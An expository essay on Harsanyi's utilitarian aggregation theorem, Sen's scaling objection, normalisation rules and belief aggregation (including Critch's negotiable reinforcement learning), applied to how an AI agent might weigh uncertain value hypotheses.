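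Under Anteriority, only each person's prospect matters, so if Ann's and Bob's individual chances stay the same, it makes no difference whether they will be happy or miserable together or one will be happy exactly when the other is miserable. Under Reduction to Prospects, society ranks lotteries as an individual would when everyone is certain to end up equally well off. Under Two-Stage Anonymity, if a coin decides between two lotteries, swapping people's places in one of them makes the whole neither better nor worse.

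From these axioms it follows that society must rank lotteries as an individual would who had an equal chance of being each person. This is Harsanyi's impartial observer from 1953, here derived as a theorem. The axioms do not imply that society ranks lotteries by total expected utility. For that, the individual ranking must also obey independence, and even then the utility may be a list of numbers instead of a single one. A reader of Gertler (2020), a forum post that introduces the paper *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* under the same title, points out that the theorem is also compatible with John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off. If the individual ranking orders prospects by their worst possible outcome, society ranks lotteries by the worst that could happen to anyone.

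We can adapt this to the agent with 100 units by giving hypothesis 1 three seats and hypothesis 2 two, in proportion to their credences, and assuming that the two utilities are comparable. The agent must then rank each division as it would rank a prospect with a 60 per cent chance of the division's utility under hypothesis 1 and a 40 per cent chance of its utility under hypothesis 2. If it ranks prospects by their expected value, it gives everything to A. If it ranks them by their worst case, it divides the units equally. Intermediate attitudes to risk allow intermediate divisions. So an agent can accept much of Harsanyi's view and still compromise, if it is cautious about risk in a way that independence forbids.

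But this doesn't help Diamond. Suppose a fair coin decides between two lotteries that both give Ann the kidney. Swapping Ann and Bob in one of them produces Diamond's toss, which under Two-Stage Anonymity is exactly as good as giving Ann the kidney outright. His opponents can therefore reject the value of the toss without relying on independence, but only by assuming something very close to what he denies. Perhaps it is more honest to argue about that assumption than about an axiom of rationality. According to McCarthy and colleagues, strong Pareto is also essentially equivalent to independence in this setting, so someone who gives up one will have trouble keeping the other. For example, judging by the worst case violates strong Pareto because it ignores an improvement in Ann's prospects whenever Bob's worst possibility stays the lowest.

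### Whether a hypothesis can have a claim to a fair chance

Diamond's case is strong because Bob can object. He needs the kidney as much as Ann does, and giving it to her outright ignores his claim. If the agent with two equally likely hypotheses funds pain relief without tossing a coin, nobody can object as Bob can. If wild places do matter, something of value is lost, but the same thing is lost when the coin favours pain relief.

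Suppose the agent can fund only one programme and gives each hypothesis a credence of ½. If it funds pain relief, the chance that it has funded what matters is ½, and tossing a coin first leaves that chance at ½. A coin toss between Ann and Bob is fairer because it moves some of the chance from one person to the other. With the hypotheses, there is only the agent's chance of being right, which the toss doesn't change. If the credences are 0.6 and 0.4, a lottery at those odds lowers that chance from 0.6 to 0.52, the same loss as from dividing the 100 units 60/40. An agent that prefers this lottery gives up about 13% of its expected success in order to treat the hypotheses fairly.

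Some reasons for drawing lots do carry over. One is protection against partiality, which the judge in Holmes's case also valued and which Epstein and Segal mention as a reason distinct from fairness. If whoever sets an AI's credences can nudge them towards a favourite cause, then under the weighted average a nudge from 0.49 to 0.51 may redirect an entire budget. Under a rule that divides the budget or draws lots in proportion to the credences, the same nudge moves two per cent of it. That is a reason to limit how far the AI's behaviour depends on numbers that somebody could manipulate, and designers could act on it without thinking that hypotheses have claims.

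Claims do matter when the hypotheses correspond to actual people, as with the fund that two groups of donors paid into. If the fund can support only one project, the agent can count the losing group's grievance as Karni or Broome would, by assigning some utility to how the fund made its decision.

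## Sen's objection and the choice of scales

Diamond and the ex post egalitarians each give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Amartya Sen also doubted the premises, but his best-known objection is about the numbers in the sum and applies even if all the premises hold. Utilitarians want to add up people's welfare, meaning how well their lives go. Harsanyi's theorem adds von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which we choose so that their expected values rank lotteries. Sen saw no reason to think that these quantities are the same. He called von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers V-values, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes his remark that "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only" when the subject is welfare.

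Suppose we could measure welfare directly, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that Ann and Bob each rank lotteries by the expected square root of their own welfare. Each then finds a sure 25 exactly as good as a coin toss between 100 and 0. An agent acting for both must either give Ann 100 and Bob nothing or give each 36. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 10 for the first option and 12 for the second, so the agent picks the second, although total welfare is 100 under the first and only 72 under the second. The agent satisfies every premise of the theorem, but it is a prioritarian about welfare rather than a utilitarian, since it adds up a concave function of each person's welfare. In 1977 Sen wrote that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity.

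John Weymark, who surveyed the debate in 1991, argued that even the use of a sum depends on which numbers we choose to represent utility. Take an agent that ranks outcomes by u₁ + u₂, and replace each person's utility u with exp(u). Because exp(u) rises with u, the new numbers rank sure outcomes for each person just as the old ones did. But exp(u₁) × exp(u₂) equals exp(u₁ + u₂), so in the new numbers the agent ranks outcomes by a product. For example, utilities of (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum, and their exponentials, (7.39, 1) and (2.72, 2.72), have the same product. The new numbers are awkward for lotteries because we have to take logarithms before averaging. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin's *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015), Weymark's point is that convenience is the only reason for the usual choice. Mongin had already suggested a better reason in 1994.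 He argued that a person's utility function also reflects how cautious they are, and that somebody acting for them presumably wants to know that. He admitted that this argument was only informal.

In a 1976 paper, Sen imagined a conversation in which a speaker much like Harsanyi asks what welfare numbers stand for, if not utilities in the usual sense, and complains that he can't relate them to behaviour. The other speaker replies that the numbers reflect his own views about welfare levels and gaps, and that the first speaker's comparisons between people are no better connected with behaviour. In a 1977 rejoinder, Harsanyi complained that Sen would have us maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare. He called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves suggests that the two men talked past each other because Harsanyi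 perhaps wanted a way to measure a quantity before accepting it as meaningful, while Sen was content with introspection.

### Whether welfare has a scale of its own

John Broome doubts that there is a separate quantity that Harsanyi's numbers fail to measure. We know that some things are better than others, but he thinks we have no clear intuitive idea of how much better, and that this idea gets its meaning from weighing goods against each other. The traveller who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam judges that a 3/4 chance of moving up from Bangkok to Cardiff just balances a 1/4 chance of moving down to Amsterdam. Calling the second step three times as large as the first only describes that balance.

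This answer appeals to anyone who shares Broome's doubt, but someone who thinks they can judge the two steps separately may say that the steps are equal and the traveller is cautious. The mathematics can't show which of them is right. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned users of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory against reading strength of preference into its numbers, and their warning became standard teaching. Mongin adds that the experimental evidence is also mostly against that reading, because utilities derived from gambles don't match the differences in preference that people reveal in other ways.

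Broome makes the related point that an agent with a complete ranking must rank options that help Ann at Bob's expense, so it already weighs one person against the other before anyone applies the theorem. Mongin thinks this ties the hidden assumption a little too closely to completeness, since an incomplete ranking would also compare some such options. But he agrees that the theorem determines the form of these comparisons rather than creating them.

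In Mongin's version of the theorem, one rule covers every possible list of utility functions. If that rule depends only on people's utilities, independence holds exactly when the rule compares gains and losses and ignores levels. For example, adding 10 to Bob's utility under every option doesn't change the ranking. A person who accepts Harsanyi's premises therefore cannot also give priority to whoever has the lowest utility. Mongin thinks using the theorem to rule out views in this way is the easiest use to defend.

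In 1986 Sen set two conditions for a real derivation of utilitarianism. The utilities must have a meaning of their own, and the weights must not depend on the utilities being added. Mongin's version of the theorem meets the second condition but leaves the first open. He wrote that only a normative claim could connect utilities derived from gambles with strength of preference.

Fleurbaey and Mongin later tried to answer Sen's objection by supplying the independent standard he had asked for. They imagine a utilitarian of the old kind, who measures welfare somehow, ranks sure outcomes by total welfare and has no view about risk. People prefer more welfare to less when outcomes are certain, but they can have any attitude to risk in welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin then assume that this utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. It follows that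 each person's welfare is the same as their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Ann and Bob each judge lotteries by the expected square root of their own welfare. A utilitarian finds the welfare distributions (100, 0) and (0, 100) equally good because their totals are equal, so by independence a fair coin toss between them is as good as either. The toss gives Ann and Bob an expected square root of 5 each, the same as a sure 25 each, so by Pareto indifference it is as good as (25, 25). But then (25, 25), with a total of 50, is as good as (100, 0), with a total of 100, which no utilitarian can accept. So if Ann and Bob are cautious about welfare, no one can rank outcomes by their total welfare and also satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

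The general proof begins by applying Harsanyi's theorem to the utilitarian. The utilitarian's W must be a sum g₁(w₁) + g₂(w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the welfare of Ann and Bob, and g₁ and g₂ are their weighted utility functions. Moving any amount of welfare from Bob to Ann leaves the total unchanged, so g₁ must rise by exactly as much as g₂ falls, whatever their starting levels. The rise in g₁ therefore cannot depend on where Ann starts, so g₁ is linear, and by the same argument so is g₂. Any other agent that satisfies Harsanyi's premises for the same two people then maximizes a weighted sum of their welfare, though perhaps with unequal weights.

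Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would refuse to extend the ranking in this way. It seems a utilitarian could refuse, though, by saying that Ann's caution concerns only Ann, that (100, 0) contains more welfare than (25, 25), and that the Pareto principle for lotteries fails when cautious people face risks. The argument won't persuade a prioritarian either, because it begins with someone who already adds up welfare. But the result does rule out a utilitarian accepting all of Harsanyi's premises while still thinking that welfare and utility diverge.

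Greaves thinks the whole dispute is about words. She imagines a team storing cubic packages in a room with several doorways, who ask whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone agrees which packages are bigger than which, but the question has no answer until someone decides whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. She compares this with "mass", which physicists before Einstein used without distinguishing two quantities that relativity separates. In her view, "well-being" was probably indeterminate in the same way before the 1940s. Harsanyi then chose one permissible meaning and proved that, given that meaning, a weighted form of utilitarianism follows from his premises.

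To test this, she looks for other scales that "well-being" might have referred to. One could count the distinguishable states of happiness between two lives, or find some quantity in the brain, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, that determines how happy a person is. But such scales need not track how much a change matters. There might be many more distinguishable states between two very happy lives than between two miserable ones, even if we judged the two gaps equally important. Utilities taken from rankings of gambles at least reflect some judgement of importance. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" either already referred to something measured on the gamble-based scale or was indeterminate, and she faults Fleurbaey and Mongin for assuming that their separate welfare function represents anything definite.

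If Greaves is right, Sen's complaint is empty, but Harsanyi's theorem also achieves less. A prioritarian could instead measure Ann's and Bob's welfare on the 0–100 scale and describe the agent that prefers (36, 36) as giving priority to the worse off. The agent's choices would be the same under both descriptions. The more judgements about amounts of welfare people already share, the less freedom there is to choose a scale. Greaves herself relies on one such judgement, that $100 does more for someone on the breadline than for someone comfortably off. With enough of them, we could no longer simply stipulate the scale.

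For an agent with value hypotheses, this part of the debate has little practical effect. Its choices depend on how each hypothesis ranks lotteries and on the weights, whatever we call the numbers. The exception is a hypothesis that comes without any ranking of lotteries. Somebody who believes that every patient's pain matters equally has a view about amounts, but may never have considered whether to prefer helping 30 patients for certain to an even chance of helping 100 or none. Designers who write this view down as "utility equals the number of patients helped" have chosen the gamble on that person's behalf.

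### What a weight measures

The weights affect choices. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because utilities taken from separate rankings share no unit. In the sum 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂, the weights are credences only if u₁ and u₂ share a unit. Otherwise each weight is a credence multiplied by a scale factor, and we can infer only the product from the agent's choices.

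Suppose one agent has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two hypotheses and measures both in the same unit. Another has credences of 0.75 and 0.25, but thinks that if wild places matter, they matter twice as much as the first agent supposes. The first agent's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the second's are 0.75 and 0.5. Both ratios are 3 to 2, so the two agents rank every lottery alike.

An observer can't tell the two agents apart by watching them learn, either. If both find evidence that is twice as likely under hypothesis 2 as under hypothesis 1, the ratio becomes 3 to 4 for each. An observer who sees an agent spend little on wild places can't tell whether it thinks they probably don't matter or probably matter a little. To find out, the observer would have to look at the agent's reasons for its credences.

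The choice of scale matters most when the hypotheses are linear. With 100 units to divide between A and B, credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and a common utility scale, the best division gives everything to A. Doubling the scale of hypothesis 2 changes the sum to 0.6x + 0.8(100 − x) = 80 − 0.2x, where x is A's share. This is largest at x = 0, so everything goes to B. With square-root utilities, the same doubling changes the ratio of A's share to B's from 0.36 : 0.16 to 0.36 : 0.64, so A's share falls from 69 units to 36. The table also includes logarithmic utilities.

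| Scale of hypothesis 2 | Units for A, linear | Units for A, square root | Units for A, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 69 | 60 |
| 1.25 | 100 | 59 | 55 |
| 2 | 0 | 36 | 43 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The linear column doesn't change until the scale passes 1.5, and then it changes completely. An agent with linear hypotheses can use a rough scale as long as the rival totals are far apart, but a mistake near the threshold makes it lose everything under one hypothesis. With strongly concave hypotheses, the same mistake causes only a moderate shift.

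Even if both hypotheses value the same things, the choice of which one to use as a common unit can change the decision. Suppose Raphael, who had one pill for Martha or the donkey, now has enough medicine to treat either one person or three donkeys, all in equal pain. He thinks it equally likely that a donkey's pain counts as much as a person's and that it counts a tenth as much. If he sets the value of treating a person at 1 under both hypotheses, treating a donkey is worth 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55. Three donkeys are then worth 1.65, so he treats the donkeys. If he sets the value of treating a donkey at 1 under both, treating a person is worth 1 or 10, which averages 5.5, so he treats the person.

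Switching from the first unit to the second multiplies one hypothesis's scale by ten. The first unit seems better here, because Raphael knows what human pain is like and his doubt is about donkeys. When the hypotheses concern quite different things, such as pain relief and wild places, there may be no similar known quantity on which to base the unit.

### Scales from the range of options

Rather than search for the true unit, we could adopt a rule that sets the scales. To compare two options, such a rule needs more information than how each hypothesis ranks those options and lotteries between them. Suppose the agent uses only that information, has equal credence in two linear hypotheses, and treats them alike. Let X give 100 units to A, let Y give 100 units to B, and let Z give 50 units to A and waste the rest. Hypothesis 1 favours X over Y and hypothesis 2 favours Y over X. The rankings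 don't show which preference is stronger, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. For the same reason, it must be indifferent between Z and Y. By transitivity, it is then indifferent between X and Z. This violates strong Pareto, because X is better than Z under hypothesis 1 and no worse under hypothesis 2.

Peitler and Schlag prove a general result of this kind. No rule can satisfy the expected-utility axioms and strong Pareto and treat everyone alike if it ignores both the other options on the menu and people's preferences about options that are not on it. Mongin similarly proves that if rescaling one person's utilities alone must never change the ranking, the only rules that meet the usual conditions are those under which a single person's strict preferences always prevail.

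Peitler and Schlag think the rule should be allowed some of this context. In one of their examples, four out of five kindergarten children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys and y gives each 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If we count only how many children prefer each option, x wins. But suppose we also ask how the first four would rank possibilities that are not on offer, such as dying of the illness themselves. On a scale that includes those possibilities, an extra toy is a tiny gain for each of them, while the fifth child loses nearly everything under x.

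They consider letting context affect the ranking either through the menu or through preferences about options outside it. In both cases, the rule may still ignore an option if, for every person, some lottery over the remaining options is equally good. Such an option is never better than the best of the others or worse than the worst, so leaving it out does not change anyone's scale.

Each approach leads to a form of relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1 and adds the results with equal weights. Suppose that for each person there is an option that is best for that person and worst for everybody else. By symmetry, the agent is indifferent among these options. The value of each option is the weight of the person it favours, so the weights must be equal. Value hypotheses should not be weighted equally, but an agent can multiply each hypothesis's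 0-to-1 utility by its credence in that hypothesis.

The first form assigns 0 and 1 to the worst and best options on the current menu, and the second assigns them to the worst and best of everything possible in the setting. Suppose that under hypothesis 1, value rises linearly with the units given to A, up to a million units. Under hypothesis 2, the first 100 units for B are equally valuable and further units add nothing. The agent has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two hypotheses and a budget of 100 units. On the menu's scale, each hypothesis runs from 0 to 1 over those 100 units, so everything goes to A. On the wider scale, a unit for A is worth only a millionth under hypothesis 1, while a unit for B is still worth a hundredth under hypothesis 2, so everything goes to B. If the budget grows to a million units, both scales give 100 units to B and the rest to A. The wider scale thus gives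 B its 100 units first at either budget, while the menu's scale does so only when the budget is large enough.

Options that nobody would choose can also change the menu's scale. Suppose the agent can give everything to A, worth (1, 0) under hypotheses 1 and 2, or everything to B, worth (0, 1), and chooses A with a total of 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose the menu then gains an option that makes pain much worse, worth −1 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2. On the new scale for hypothesis 1, giving everything to A is still worth 1, but giving everything to B is worth 0.5. The total for B rises to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 while the total for A stays at 0.6, so the agent switches to B. Anyone who can add options to the menu can therefore change the agent's choice by adding bad ones.

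Peitler and Schlag apply the wider scale to a pricing problem. A firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay. Economists usually add it up in dollars, but Peitler and Schlag measure each group's surplus as a share of what the group would get if the firm sold at cost. Selling at cost would give students a surplus of $40,000 and adults a surplus of $245,000. They assume in this case that the groups are equally large.

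| Policy | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total in dollars | Total of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.50 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.39 |

The dollar total is higher with one price, and the total of shares is higher with two. If students make up less than about 29 per cent of consumers, the total of shares is also higher with one price. On the menu's scale, the two policies tie when the groups are the same size, because with only two policies each group has 1 under the one it prefers and 0 under the other. A defender of the dollar scale could point out that adults gain enough from the single price to compensate the students in full. Peitler and Schlag reply that such payments usually don't happen. They also show that the surplus ranking can change if we measure surplus in units of the other good instead of money.

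### Variance and bargaining

A utility function's range depends only on its best and worst options. Another method uses all the options by giving every utility function the same variance, a measure of how far its values spread around their average. We do this by dividing each function by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

The range and variance methods can disagree. Suppose an agent can fund one of ten projects and has credence 0.6 in hypothesis 1 and 0.4 in hypothesis 2. Under hypothesis 1, five projects have utility 1 and the rest have 0. Under hypothesis 2, only one project has utility 1, and it is not among those five. Utilities already run from 0 to 1 under both hypotheses, so the range method leaves them unchanged and picks one of the five. The variance method divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 for hypothesis 1 and 0.3 for hypothesis 2. The five projects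 then score 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the project that is good under hypothesis 2 scores 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, so the variance method picks that one. It gives more weight to a hypothesis under which good projects are rare.

That may be reasonable for a hypothesis with one great concern. But the result depends on how we count the projects. Four of the ten are worthless under both hypotheses. If we remove them, five of the remaining six are good under hypothesis 1 and one is good under hypothesis 2, so the standard deviations are equal and the agent goes back to following hypothesis 1. Splitting one worthless project into several would have the opposite effect. To use variance, designers need a principled list of options, or a probability for each, and neither hypothesis includes one.

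Bargaining theory suggests setting the zero at what each party would get without an agreement. Peitler and Schlag adapt their menu rule this way. They leave out every option that is worse than disagreement for any party, scale each party's utility from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best remaining option, and add the scaled utilities. They compare this rule with Nash's product and with a solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, under which each of two parties gets the same fraction of the most it could gain from an agreement.

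In Peitler and Schlag's example, one party's utility is linear in its share of a good, and the other's is steeply concave, equal to its share raised to the power 2/5. Both utilities run from 0 to 1, with 0 for disagreement. With 100 units to divide, the concave party gets about 22 under the sum, 29 under Nash's product and 35 under the equal-fraction rule. So the combining rule matters even after everyone agrees on the scales. The sum gives the concave party least because, beyond 22 units, each further unit adds less to its utility than it takes from the other party's. Nash's product and the equal-fraction rule both give up independence, and Peitler and Schlag prefer the sum for that reason.

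It is less clear what disagreement means for value hypotheses. If it means that the resource goes to waste, both hypotheses start from zero and the method reduces to equal ranges. If it means that the agent follows its most probable hypothesis, bargaining cannot improve the outcome for the other. With linear hypotheses and 100 units to divide, any option except giving everything to A is then worse than disagreement under hypothesis 1.

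Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu's scale for bargaining, where fairness concerns what the parties can achieve together, and the wider scale for public policy, where a government makes many decisions and should judge them consistently. They advise choosing only between these two scales, because a planner who can tailor the context to each case can justify almost any choice. An AI system that makes many decisions is more like the government than the bargainers. Its designers would do better to fix the scales before they know which options will come up, but this requires them to decide what the best and worst possible outcomes are under each hypothesis.

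## Value hypotheses that disagree about facts or time, or leave options unranked

Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities in a lottery as given, so all the parties use the same ones. Real parties often disagree about probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) observe in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree about how to get them.

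Economists describe such disagreements with a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, in which people rank acts instead of lotteries. An act assigns an outcome to each way the world might be. One example is "pain relief succeeds if it rains tomorrow, and otherwise nothing does". Each person ranks acts by expected utility, using their own utility function and their own probabilities for events.

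### Why beliefs and values don't combine

Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's result does not hold in this framework. If the parties differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, an agent with one utility function and one set of probabilities can satisfy the Pareto condition only by following a single party. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had published a similar impossibility result in 1979.

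To see where the conflict comes from, suppose Ann cares only about the pain programme and Bob only about the wild places programme. Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and Bob thinks it is 0.2, but they agree about the odds on a roulette wheel.

On one act, pain relief succeeds if it rains. Ann finds this act exactly as good as a 0.8 chance of success on the wheel, and Bob gets nothing from either. By Pareto indifference, the agent must also find the two equally good, so if it cares about pain relief at all, its own probability of rain must be 0.8. By the same reasoning about the act on which the wild places programme succeeds if it rains, the agent's probability of rain must be 0.2 if it cares about wild places at all. It can't hold both probabilities, so it has to ignore either Ann's programme or Bob's.

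### The duel

The Pareto condition seems much less reasonable when people disagree about facts than it did for lotteries. Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who may fight a duel, though either can back down. For each, winning has utility 1, not fighting 0 and dying −5. Each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting and prefers the duel.

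The two men can't both be right about the odds. If the chances are even, each should expect −2, and whatever the chances are, their utilities add up to −4 once one of them is dead. Yet the Pareto condition requires anyone acting for both men to favour the duel. Gilboa and colleagues, using Mongin's term, call this spurious unanimity, since the men agree only because their opposite values and opposite beliefs cancel out. The ex post egalitarians also distrusted unanimity about gambles, but they objected to inequality and assumed agreed probabilities, whereas here at least one of the men is wrong about the facts. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

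They fix this by applying the Pareto condition only when everyone agrees on the probability of every event that two acts depend on. If everyone is indifferent between two such acts, the agent must be indifferent too. They prove that the agent meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of the parties' probabilities.

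The half about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The half about probabilities is more surprising, because the condition does not involve disputed events. The proof starts with an event to which every party gives probability ½. Betting on it and betting against it are equally good for every party, so they must be equally good for the agent, whose probability is therefore also ½. Suppose that Ann gives rain 0.8 and frost 0.2, while Bob gives rain 0.2 and frost 0.8. If a fair coin decides whether a bet is on rain or on frost, both think the bet has an even chance of winning. The agent must agree, so its probabilities for rain and frost must add up to 1. Similar steps with other mixtures show that the agent's probability for any event is a fixed weighted average of the parties' probabilities.

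The theorem doesn't tie the weights on beliefs to the weights on utilities. An agent acting for a meteorologist and a farmer could adopt the meteorologist's beliefs about rain and still weight their interests equally. If the agent in the duel example weights both beliefs and utilities equally, it gives each man an even chance of winning and assigns the duel an expected utility of −4, compared with 0 for not fighting.

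An agent that averages two parties' beliefs can treat events as correlated even when both parties consider them independent. Suppose Ann thinks rain has probability 0.8 in each of two distant towns, independently, and Bob thinks it has probability 0.2 in each, also independently. The averaged probability of rain is 0.5 in each town, but the averaged probability of rain in both is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, whereas independence would give 0.25. This correlation makes sense if the agent is unsure whose forecasts to trust, because rain in the first town is evidence that Ann is the better forecaster.

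Spurious unanimity can arise even when people agree about beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers people who have a range of plausible probabilities and rank one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high at every probability in that range. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, must compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the first state's probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

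At a probability of 0.8, Ann expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform. At 0.2, Bob also expects 10, so neither can call the status quo at least as good. Kurata and Nakamura examine a condition called Pareto\*, which says that if nobody finds one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. Under Pareto\*, an agent acting for Ann and Bob can't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. But the reform's total is −40 in both states, so any agent that adds their utilities with equal weights must prefer the status quo. In general, an agent obeying Pareto\* can give weight to two people's utilities only if both have the same single probability distribution; sharing a range of distributions isn't enough.

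They repair this by applying the condition only when people's tastes agree about the outcomes at stake. The agent's utility is then still a weighted sum. If we take any one plausible probability from each party, some weighted average of them must also lie within the agent's own range. For example, if Ann's range is 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3, the agent cannot settle on 0.8 alone, because no weighted average of 0.6 and 0.2 equals 0.8.

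### Weights that follow the better forecaster

An agent that starts from averaged beliefs and then learns from evidence will come to rely more on whichever party forecasts better, but its weights on the parties' utilities will stay fixed. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that those weights must also change if the parties require the full Pareto condition, with each judging by their own beliefs.

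Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, considers two parties, or principals, who may build one machine to act for both of them. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares about its colour. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10 per cent chance that it will look green, and Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

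If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If instead it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour, but no robot with fixed weights would choose it. Whatever the colour, such a robot gives Bob everything if the weight on Alice's utility is below ⅓, splits the cake if it is between ⅓ and ⅔, and gives Alice everything if it is above ⅔.

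The robot can settle the bet by multiplying each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the robot observed. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows what the robot then does, and what it would do if the two disagreed less or not at all.

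| Probability of red, Alice and Bob | Weights after seeing red | All to Alice | Split | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

In the first row, the robot gives Alice the cake. In the second, it splits the cake because the disagreement is too small to make a bet worthwhile for both. In the third, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, so both weights shrink by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. This constant ratio is Harsanyi's fixed weighting, which Critch derives as a special case.

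His proof treats the weights as probabilities. A policy that no other policy beats for both principals maximizes w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂] for some weights, where each expectation uses that principal's own beliefs. The same formula describes one agent facing a hidden coin with probabilities w₁ and w₂. If the coin lands one way, Alice's beliefs and utility function are correct, and if it lands the other way, Bob's are. This agent would update its probabilities for the coin by Bayes' rule as evidence came in, which is what the multiplication above does.

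*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the theorem for any number of principals. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) build a simple agent of this kind and study its behaviour in a small environment.

The cake example has the same structure as the duel. Alice and Bob both favour the bet because each expects to win it, and they can't both be right about the odds. Whatever the true probability of red, the bet yields a total of 30 and splitting yields 40. An agent that averaged their beliefs and weighted their utilities equally would therefore split the cake.

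Which agent is better depends on what the parties' agreement is for. Critch wants to make joint ownership attractive enough that two nations would share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build one each. Each nation will decide whether to sign based on what it expects to happen, so its own beliefs have to count. An official who decides on other people's behalf has no such reason to act on beliefs the official thinks are false.

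The scheme is demanding even for nations. It assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch concedes that they may gain by misreporting their beliefs, and Critch and Russell add that the parties must stay willing to honour the arrangement after its bets are settled. If the robot saw five cakes, all red, and the principals treated the colours as independent, Alice's weight would be about 59,000 times Bob's, which would give Bob a strong reason to switch the robot off.

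### One world model, and facts that come with values

An AI agent that is unsure of its values usually avoids these problems. If it has a single probability distribution over what each action will lead to, and its value hypotheses only assign utilities to outcomes, then all the hypotheses evaluate the same lotteries and Harsanyi's theorem applies unchanged. New evidence about the weather changes the lotteries but not the weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, defends the same approach for people, in which an agent uses the preferences they would have if they shared its probabilities. He points out that settling bets in Critch's way is worse for society when the agent knows more than its principals do. The agent needs a single distribution because Ann and Bob still disagreed over the reform when they shared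 a range of probabilities.

The problem returns if the hypotheses include beliefs. Designers may learn a reward function from people's choices between actions instead of their views about outcomes, and the score it gives an action then reflects what those people expected the action to do. A reward function fitted to either gentleman's choices would score the duel at 0.1 and backing down at 0. Averaging the two scores favours the duel, however accurate the agent's own estimate of the odds is. If the agent had instead learned how much each man values winning, losing and staying at home, it could apply its own odds and would reject the duel.

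Sometimes a value hypothesis does depend on a fact. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.4 to the view that fish matter morally because they feel pain. It then gets a positive result from a test that is twice as likely to be positive if fish feel pain than if they don't. The agent should raise its credence to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. It remains consistent because it has one probability distribution over both the facts and which hypothesis is right. Mongin's result doesn't apply, since the value of an outcome may now vary with the hypothesis. Critch's hidden coin is close to a literal description of this agent's situation.

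Whether the agent should reason like this depends on whether the facts actually bear on the values. Whether fish feel pain bears on whether fish matter, but the colour of a cake has no bearing on whether Alice's interests matter more than Bob's. An agent that copied each person's beliefs and values as a package would give good forecasters more influence over what it treats as right. Critch notes that many regard such mixing of "is" and "ought" as a mistake, but suggests that something like it may explain why some people feel they have found the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

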